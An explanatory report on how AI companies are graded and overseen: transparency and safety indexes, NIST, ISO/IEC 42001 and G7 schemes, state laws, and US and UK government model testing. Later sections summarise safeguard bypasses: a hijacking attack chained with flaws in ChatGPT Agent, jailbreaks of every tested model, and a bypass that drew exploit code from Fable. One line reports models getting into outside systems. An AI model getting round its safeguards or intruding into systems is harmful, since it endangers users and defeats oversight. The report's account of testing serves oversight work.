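Researchers at Stanford and other universities have graded companies three times since October 2023 on how open they are about their foundation models. These are large models that people can adapt to many tasks, and they include all frontier models. Each edition has 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. In 2025, 34 indicators concerned the resources behind a model, such as training data, computing power and the pay of people who prepare the data. Another 30 concerned the model itself, including its risks and release, and 36 covered what happens after release, such as how people use the model and how the company handles misuse.

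Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe the latest scoring process:

1. The team asks each company for a report on its flagship model that addresses all 100 indicators.
2. If an important company does not send one, the team may compile a report from public sources. In 2025 an AI agent helped with the search, and researchers checked what it found.
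3. Two researchers score every indicator separately. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4 per cent of 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion.
4. The company sees its scores and can dispute them or disclose more. This stage added 9.7 points to the average score in 2025.

| Edition | Companies scored | Who compiled the information | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
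| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

Meta came first in 2023, and Amazon came last with 12 points. In 2025, IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

### Why the average rose and then fell

The 2024 team kept the same 100 indicators and the same standard for awarding a point, so neither explains the rise. The main change was that companies now submitted their own reports. Each company disclosed previously unpublished information relevant to an average of 16.6 indicators. The eight companies in both editions gained 19 points on average, close to the 21-point rise in the overall average, so changes in the list of companies explain little of the rise.

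AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 75 points for the same model, Jurassic-2, because the public could now learn much more about it. Some of the new information was less impressive, such as companies clarifying that they had not used human workers to create training data.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Nine companies appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and six of them had also appeared in 2023.

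| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 |

The average for these nine companies fell six points, from 55 in 2024 to 49 in 2025, while the overall average fell 17. Most of the overall fall therefore came from changes in which companies were scored. The five that left had averaged about 63, and the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

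Even the six-point fall is hard to interpret, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same and 55 were new. The researchers also made some criteria stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for loosely describing what its model could do, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

Still, some companies clearly became less open. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4. Mistral switched from a flagship model with public weights to a closed one, and this time it did not submit a report. Wan and colleagues' data support a real decline in openness at several companies, but not a 17-point decline across the industry.

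### The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index covers fewer companies but is broader in scope, grading how responsibly they develop and release AI. The first edition came out in November 2024. The fourth, published in July 2026, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What reviewers consider | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing | C+ |
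| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents, military use | B- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How companies identify, measure and reduce severe risks | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds humans | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure, protection for whistleblowers | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | Openness about models and incidents, voluntary pledges, views on regulation | B+ |

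The Future of Life Institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent companies a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, judging them against fixed standards rather than against each other. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get each company's overall score.

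| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The letter grades exaggerate some differences in score and hide others. xAI missed a passing grade by 0.05 points, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C although their scores were 0.27 points apart.

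Four of the eight companies in both editions received a lower grade in July, and only Meta received a higher one. Worse conduct may explain some of the lower grades, but the institute had also added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use. Both belong to the current harms category, in which xAI received an F after reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexualised images of others, including children. xAI also ignored the survey for the first time. The institute stopped collecting evidence before July's disclosures that OpenAI and Anthropic models had got into outside systems, so the grades do not reflect them.

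### Who chooses the criteria

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the issues it grades. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, argues that a lack of regulation has put AI companies in a "race to the bottom", according to an article on Magzter. The news section of the institute's page *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* lists a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI rules, launched in early 2026. Some of the reviewers are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which advocates AI regulation, and David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk.

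One indicator gives companies credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A careful company could reasonably reject that policy. But if a reviewer weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally, this one would account for at most 0.07 points of the overall score.

The choice of domains matters more. Existential safety counts for a sixth of the total grade, and no company scored above a D+ in it. But recalculating the totals from the published letter grades without that domain leaves the top four and bottom three companies in the same order, so the institute's priorities seem to lower every company's grade more than they change the ranking.

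The Stanford team also has potential conflicts of interest, which it discloses. Its host institute has partnerships with Google and with IBM, the top scorer, and one of the index's leaders helped write the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Wan and colleagues say that the industry partnerships did not affect the scores. Readers can check these scores more easily than those in the AI Safety Index, because the Stanford team publishes a report for each company and awards points one indicator at a time. Someone who thinks water use is irrelevant can remove that point and recalculate the total. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence but keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

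The two scorecards use different criteria, but their rankings are partly similar. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI lead the eight companies that appear in the latest edition of both, while xAI and Mistral are near the bottom. This is some evidence that the rankings don't depend entirely on either team's preferences, though both scorecards favour companies that disclose more.

### Did grading change what companies did?

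There is good evidence that the Stanford index led companies to disclose more. The new information that companies published in 2024 appeared in reports the researchers had requested, and some companies set up internal procedures to produce these reports. In 2025, almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of the researchers' examples, so IBM evidently wrote them with the index's criteria in mind.

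The index also scores companies on whether they disclose how they protect model weights, the subject on which signatories of the 2023 White House pledge had published least. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies disclosed enough to earn the point, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of those disclosures. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which had both cited security as a reason for withholding other information, so they apparently saw little danger in this disclosure.

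But the pressure seems to depend on who a company's customers are. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points in 2025, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers and 23 for the two that focus on consumers. A business that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has a reason to ask how the developer made it. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid the lowest scores but gain little from earning the highest.

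Safety practices that companies adopted because of their grades are harder to find. The AI Safety Index has led companies to disclose some useful facts. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. Meta's grade rose after it published a more detailed safety framework, but approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States may explain the new framework just as well. Reviewers have complained since earlier editions that companies rarely set numerical danger thresholds, and they repeated the complaint in July 2026. The four companies that weakened their promises to pause knew the institute would grade them.

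Some of the best evidence that publicity can improve a product comes from face recognition. Bommasani and colleagues recount an audit that found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups in systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii. About a year later, researchers found that all three companies had narrowed the gaps considerably. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had gaps about as large as those it had found in the other companies' systems.

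The comparison group makes the study more convincing than a before-and-after test, though the study covered only five systems and had no earlier measurements for Amazon or Kairos. The auditors could also test the products directly. Most AI safety grades give a company a less specific fault to fix.

### Paperwork, secrecy and refusal

Critics can fairly object that companies earn many of these points by writing documents. IBM scored 95 for telling the public a great deal about its model, which does not establish that the model is safe. On some indicators, a company could get a point by explaining that it lacked the information and naming the supplier that had it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly warns that the institute's grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

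The Stanford team claims only to measure openness, which matters because outsiders cannot criticise a risk test that a company does not publish. The AI Safety Index also rates companies partly on what they do, not only on their documents. For example, Meta's whistleblower policy was reasonable as written, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it.

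A more serious weakness is that graders depend on public material. The Future of Life Institute admits that it cannot verify companies' claims and often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice. In the 2025 Stanford index, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while those whose reports the researchers compiled averaged 25. The averages were much closer, at 4.6 and 3.5, on six indicators where any evidence would be public, such as released weights or terms of use. Companies that did not submit a report were somewhat less open, but much of the 29-point gap probably reflects who wrote the report.

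Companies can also refuse to take part, and more of them now do. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies that the Stanford team approached submitted reports. In 2025, only seven of 23 did. The researchers scored six of the others anyway and left out the remaining ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, so those ten avoided a possible low score. One company said it was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

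The Future of Life Institute grades companies whether or not they answer its survey, and it counts a response in their favour. Mistral did not answer and came last. Mistral said the criteria did not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, which notes that the company lets users download and modify its models. The objection is partly fair, because one indicator covers whether a developer stops people from removing safeguards through further training, which is very difficult once anyone can download the weights. But a company with open models can still publish a safety framework, and Mistral had promised at Seoul to publish one.

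## Voluntary standards from NIST, ISO and the G7

Scorecards grade only a few well-known AI developers. A retail chain that uses software to rank job applicants will probably never appear in one, even if it rejects thousands of them. Three voluntary schemes cover such businesses as well as the companies that build frontier models.

| | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | G7 Hiroshima reporting framework |
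|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The US government's standards agency | Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC | The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, at the G7's request |
| What an organisation does | Follows as much of the guidance as it likes | Sets up a management system and can pay for an audit | Answers a set of questions for publication |
| Who checks | Nobody | A private certification body | Nobody certifies the answers |
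| Best figure for uptake | No reliable count | No reliable count | 25 reports in the first round |

### The NIST framework applied to a hiring tool

NIST published its framework in January 2023. The guidance is free, and an organisation does not have to register or tell anyone that it is using it. The framework divides the work into four functions:

- Govern: decide who is responsible for AI risks and how much risk is acceptable.
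- Map: work out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- Measure: test for those problems and keep track of them.
- Manage: decide which problems matter most, then fix them, accept them or stop using the system.

Suppose the shop chain, under Map, has identified a risk that its software unfairly rejects older applicants. Under Measure, it should choose a suitable test, run it, record the results and the test's limits, and involve someone who did not build the tool. As a hypothetical example, 500 people under 40 apply in one month and the software puts 150 of them forward for interview, or 30 per cent. Of 200 applicants aged 40 or over, it puts forward 36, or 18 per cent. The older group's rate is 0.6 times the younger group's. Under a long-standing rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The software would have needed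 to put forward 12 more older applicants to reach 0.8.

The framework has no pass mark of its own, so the managers decide what to do next. They could change the software, have people review the rejected applications, or drop the tool. They could also write down why they accept the gap and still say they follow NIST.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has to suit hospitals and banks, among other organisations, so a single pass mark would make little sense. NIST writes supplements, called profiles, for particular uses to address some of these differences. It has one for generative AI, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for another on critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

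The framework's content also depends on who is in government. The online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) notes that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The revision is still in progress. The instruction does not mention bias tests like the shop chain's, so their future may depend on how broadly NIST interprets it.

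### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is the first international standard for AI management systems, according to EVS's *ISO/IEC 42001*, an introduction from Estonia's standards body. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation runs some part of its work. To earn a certificate, an organisation must among other things:

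1. decide which of its activities the system will cover;
2. adopt an AI policy and give named people responsibility for it;
3. assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people;
4. choose safeguards from the standard's list and justify any that it leaves out;
5. audit itself, report to senior management and correct what goes wrong.

Private certification bodies, not ISO, carry out audits and issue certificates, and the organisation being audited pays. This is an obvious conflict of interest, and one remedy is for a national accreditation body to check the auditors. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), sets out what AI auditors need to show they are competent and consistent. It was published in July 2025, about a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001, the standard they audit against. Certification was already under way by then, and KPMG, which sells help with getting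 certified, had published its guide *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2025) in May.

Still, this is an external check, which neither of the other two schemes has. An auditor can ask the shop chain for its test results and for evidence that somebody acted on them. But the auditor judges the process, so the shop chain, with its ratio of 0.6, could hold the same certificate as a rival whose software treats both age groups equally, provided both had sound procedures and followed them.

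The same limit applies to frontier developers. A certificate does not show that a model would refuse to help with a biological weapon, or that its developer would stop at any particular danger level. It may not cover the model at all, because the developer chooses the scope.

### What companies report under the Hiroshima framework

The G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, agreed a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI in 2023, under Japan's presidency. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page describes a questionnaire based on those actions, which covers topics such as how an organisation assesses risks, reports incidents and shares information. The OECD publishes the answers and invites organisations to update them every year.

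The OECD does not endorse or certify the companies that file reports, though it lists them on its website, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The reports are the companies' own accounts, as is most of the evidence behind the White House scores. But because the companies all answer the same questions, it is easier to see when one has avoided a question.

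The first version suited developers better than it suited the businesses that use their products. The second, launched on 28 May 2026, has separate questions for companies that develop models, companies that build applications on them, and deployers, which is the term OECD (2026) uses for companies that only use the results. The shop chain would answer as a deployer, and the firm that sold it the hiring tool would answer as an application developer.

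### How many organisations take part

The Hiroshima framework has the most reliable participation figures. Ten large companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had pledged to take part by its launch in February 2025, and the first round produced 25 reports. Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed 20 of these for the OECD later that year.

More than 50 organisations then promised to report under the second version. The list includes Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Many of the others are French, and France hosted the launch, so the list may partly reflect who was invited. These are promises to file, so they should not be added to the 25 reports. The OECD has since begun to analyse the new submissions, starting with *Inside AI risk management*.

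There is no good worldwide total for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. ISO's annual survey counts certificates for its management standards, and *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary by the certification firm GlobalSTD, lists 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001, the equivalent standard for information security. The summary does not list ISO/IEC 42001. A small number of certificates is unlikely to be the reason, because the summary includes a standard with only 26.

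Even a published total would need careful interpretation. The survey's count for ISO 9001, the general quality standard, rose from 837,978 in 2023 to 1,474,118 a year later. For such an old standard, this 76 per cent rise probably reflects changes in reporting more than new certificates. ISO now takes its figures from a database of accredited certificates, which should be more consistent but will miss any certificate that nobody uploads.

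Adoption of the NIST framework is even harder to count because it leaves no public record. Consultancy surveys are used instead, but they are weak evidence. For example, KPMG Canada (2026) cites a survey by its parent network when it describes AI governance as a key priority for Canadian executives. The firm sells advice on AI governance, and executives who call something a priority may not have adopted any standard. The same announcement does document that KPMG Canada itself had just earned an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and planned to share the experience with clients.

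A fifth of businesses in the European Union used AI in 2025, according to EVS, so even if several thousand certificates have been issued, they would cover only a small share of the businesses using AI.

### How an optional standard gains force

A standard that is optional in law can become hard to refuse in practice, most simply when a customer's contract requires it. Suppose a certificate costs the hiring-tool maker $60,000 a year in fees and staff time, and one large employer, whose business brings the company $200,000 a year in profit, will buy only from certified suppliers. The company will get the certificate, whatever it thinks of the standard. If the contract also lets the employer cancel when the certificate lapses, the company has a reason to renew it.

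Salesforce, which sells software to businesses, makes a similar case for the Hiroshima reports in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. Salesforce has an interest in making that argument, but the argument fits the Stanford finding that companies selling mainly to other businesses disclose the most.

As a buyer, a government can do the same by making compliance with a standard a condition of its contracts. This can reach companies that no AI law covers, but only those that seek government contracts.

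Insurers could also add pressure by charging companies less if they follow a standard, or by refusing to cover those that do not. But insurers lack good data on whether companies that follow a standard cause fewer losses, and they need that data to set a sensible discount.

Regulators may also treat optional guidance as a measure of reasonable care. KPMG thinks this could happen with NIST's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity. A company that ignored well-known guidance would then have to explain why.

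The most direct route is a law that protects companies that follow a standard. Texas has such a law, and Colorado passed one but later repealed it.

| | Texas | Colorado's 2024 act | Colorado's 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Repealed before it took effect | Applies from 1 January 2027, with state enforcement on hold |
| Main rule for a hiring tool | No intentional unlawful discrimination | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and yearly impact assessments | Notice to applicants, an explanation after a rejection, and human review on request |
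| Reward for following a standard | Part of one defence | Part of a defence | None |

### The Texas defence is narrower than it looks

In Texas, following NIST's guidance protects a company from liability only if the company also discovers its own violation through an internal review. For this defence, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) requires substantial compliance with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or with another nationally or internationally recognised framework. ISO/IEC 42001 would presumably count. A company also escapes liability, without having to comply with a recognised framework, if it discovers the violation through feedback, through testing such as red-teaming, or by following a state agency's guidelines.

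So a company that finds a violation by red-teaming can use this defence without following NIST's guidance, but the defence doesn't help a company that learns of the violation from the attorney general's letter, even if it follows NIST's guidance perfectly. That company may not need the defence, because it has 60 days to fix the problem before the state can sue. The defence therefore matters most for violations that a company cannot fix, which carry penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 each.

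The prohibitions are also narrow. The Texas law forbids discrimination only when it is intentional, and it specifies that unequal results are not enough to prove intent. The shop chain's ratio of 0.6 would not break this law by itself, so a NIST-based review would remove little liability. A company that set out to discriminate seems unlikely to be caught by its own internal review.

Because the Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, the conditions for the defence change whenever NIST revises the profile, without a vote in Texas. This keeps the law up to date but gives whoever directs NIST some control over a state law.

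The defence in the AI law does not apply to claims under other laws either. Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, reported that Texas sued OpenAI on 23 October under its older law against deceptive trade practices, seeking up to $10,000 per violation. Following a framework might still help OpenAI argue that it took care.

### Colorado withdrew its defence before anyone could use it

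Colorado's 2024 act gave companies a stronger reason to adopt a standard, because it imposed a broader duty. Companies had to take reasonable care to prevent their AI systems from discriminating, whether intentionally or not. A company accused of a violation had a defence if it had found and fixed the problem and also followed a recognised framework, such as NIST's or ISO/IEC 42001.

The legislature repealed the act in May 2026, weeks before its start date of 30 June. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises companies that built a programme to qualify for the defence to keep it as sound practice, although "the statute no longer rewards it". Another law firm's analysis, Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, considers the loss of the defence less significant than it appears. That seems right about legal risk,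 since the repeal also removed the duty of care. It is still a loss for anyone who hoped the law would lead more companies to adopt the standards.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, regulates individual decisions more than company procedures. From 1 January 2027, an employer whose software materially influences hiring must tell applicants about it. Within 30 days of a rejection, the employer must explain the decision and the software's role in it. Applicants can ask to correct wrong personal data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the decision. An unfairly rejected 55-year-old would probably find these rights more useful than the employer's certificate, though they do less for people who never ask for a review.

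Enforcement will start after the duties take effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the original act in April, and a court order bars the attorney general from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request to block the law. xAI has 28 days to make that request once the state adopts its final rules. The state had not adopted them by 26 October.

### Do adopters behave differently?

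No published study appears to compare organisations that use any of these three schemes with similar organisations that do not, so nobody can say with confidence that NIST's framework, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a Hiroshima report has made AI safer. Wang and colleagues list the NIST framework and the G7 code among voluntary measures, and warn that a company can claim to follow such a measure without changing anything.

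A fair test would have to account for self-selection, as in the case of Alder and Birch. ISO/IEC 42001 looks like the easiest of the three to study because its certificates are dated. Researchers could check whether hiring tools treat different groups more equally after their makers are certified, and compare them with the tools of uncertified rivals, much as others have studied ISO's environmental certificate. To study NIST's framework, they would first have to find out who uses it.

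## United States government testing of models before release

Since 2024 a small office in the US Commerce Department has tested models directly, with the developers' consent, whereas an ISO auditor examines a company's procedures. Until June 2026 a company could apparently decline without penalty. Then the department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, and government requests became harder to refuse.

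### What American testers receive

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute, a new unit within NIST. The institute would get access to major new models before and after release, and would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding.

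The Trump administration renamed the unit the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs to match the administration's AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that every major US frontier developer now took part, though Meta was not among the five companies with agreements.

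CAISI tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers can then measure what the model itself can do, which matters because someone may later bypass the safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

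By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST's announcement did not list the models or give any results, and outsiders cannot tell from the total how often testers found a problem or what the developer did about it. CAISI does publish some of its work. For example, its joint assessment with the UK AI Security Institute found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed leading American closed models in cyber capability.

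Congress has never given CAISI permanent legal standing, so an administration can easily redirect it. In spring 2026, CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. White House officials were reportedly concerned about Burns's ties to Anthropic.

### How Britain's access compares

Sanger (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that the American institute has been a "bit player" and that Britain has a far larger and more powerful one. Developers take part voluntarily in Britain too. The British institute had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). That is not obviously more than CAISI's 40 evaluations, although one model can be evaluated several times.

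The clearest difference is in how much testers have been able to see. In May 2025 the British institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company provided:

- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public;
- versions of its models with some guardrails removed;
- its internal rules on biological misuse;
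- the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users;
- the option to switch off some defences in order to test others separately.

OpenAI reports giving CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, for a security test that summer. The two projects had different purposes, so the gap may not reflect how much the company trusted each institute. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both institutes access at various stages of a model's development.

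### Faults that government testers found

In July 2025 CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Other protections at first seemed to make the flaws useless to an attacker, but CAISI got past them by combining the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent. The full attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

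The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, the company changed its products, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its classifiers. Some of the faults were configuration mistakes that let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation.

These fixes are stronger evidence than most voluntary schemes can offer that outside testing led to changes the company would not otherwise have made, because each followed a specific fault that OpenAI's own staff had apparently missed. But CAISI attacked the released version of ChatGPT Agent, so that case is better evidence for government testing in general than for testing before release. The British work began about two months before ChatGPT Agent came out and continued through the launch of GPT-5 in August. Both accounts come from OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting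 the partnership as a success and no obligation to mention findings it ignored.

Testing also does not make a model secure. By December 2025 the British institute had found ways around the safeguards on every model it had tested, though this took 40 times as long as it once had. In 2026 it found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

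### The June 2026 executive order

Anthropic's April announcement of its Mythos model, with its exceptional hacking ability, pushed the administration towards a more formal process. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, days after postponing a nearly identical draft, as Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reported. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process with these steps:

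1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and codebreaking service, decides after consulting other officials. The decision rests on classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
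4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model before everyone else.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, not before the public release. If the government used all 30 and the partners then had the model for two weeks, the public would get it 44 days after the government did.

The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. It has no procedure for refusing a release and does not specify what should happen if reviewers find a serious danger. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a guide from the law firm Skadden, that the order sets no penalty for companies that do not take part, but that these companies may be at a disadvantage when they compete for government contracts or seek to become trusted partners.

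Coverage depends on cyber capabilities, so the process would not cover a model that was highly capable in biology but only mediocre at hacking. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements, but the order gave CAISI's parent agency, NIST, only a consulting role.

The NSA's director helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, assess the tests, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The extra assessment would take time, but the centres it names already have secure facilities and defence contracts.

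### Eighteen days of export controls

Ten days after the order, the government took a far more forceful step, and it used a different law to do so.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires an export licence for both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
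| 26 June | The department exempts certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request |
| 30 June | The department ends the licence requirement |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 8 July | The administration clears GPT-5.6 for broad release |

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials on 11 June about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called too. A source at Anthropic told Axios that on the afternoon of 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not, and the Commerce Department then sent a letter.

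The letter barred foreign nationals anywhere from accessing the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. Reuters later obtained a copy. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) reported that the letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models.

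Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown the report, also thought the government had overreacted. In her view, the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask.

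If those comparisons are right, the controls kept very little from an attacker. But officials had some reason to worry about even a minor bypass, because Anthropic itself describes the underlying model as better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and a broader bypass could have been much more serious. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by fixing the problem or pausing access, and that the company had been "overly confident".

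Early testing did not prevent this dispute. Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the American government, the British institute and others on thousands of hours of red-teaming, and a source close to the company told Axios that officials had not objected to the release. The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a method with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. It would score jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find.

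The legal basis was also doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), found some factual support for the worry about foreign intelligence services but no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give it the power over remote access that it apparently assumed it already had. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive struck down.

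The controls ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The new classifier also caused more false alarms during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, technical staff to work with its testers, and computing power.

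The department wrote in a letter of 30 June that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) also reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed this.

### The framework nobody outside can read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline at the start of August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. On 4 August officials discussed it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and those present agreed to the arrangement. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

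Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together leaked details of the framework from sources and other news reports. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, although a source told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Developers should submit models that are almost ready to launch, and officials from several agencies will review them. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, and the company may have to limit its own employees' access.

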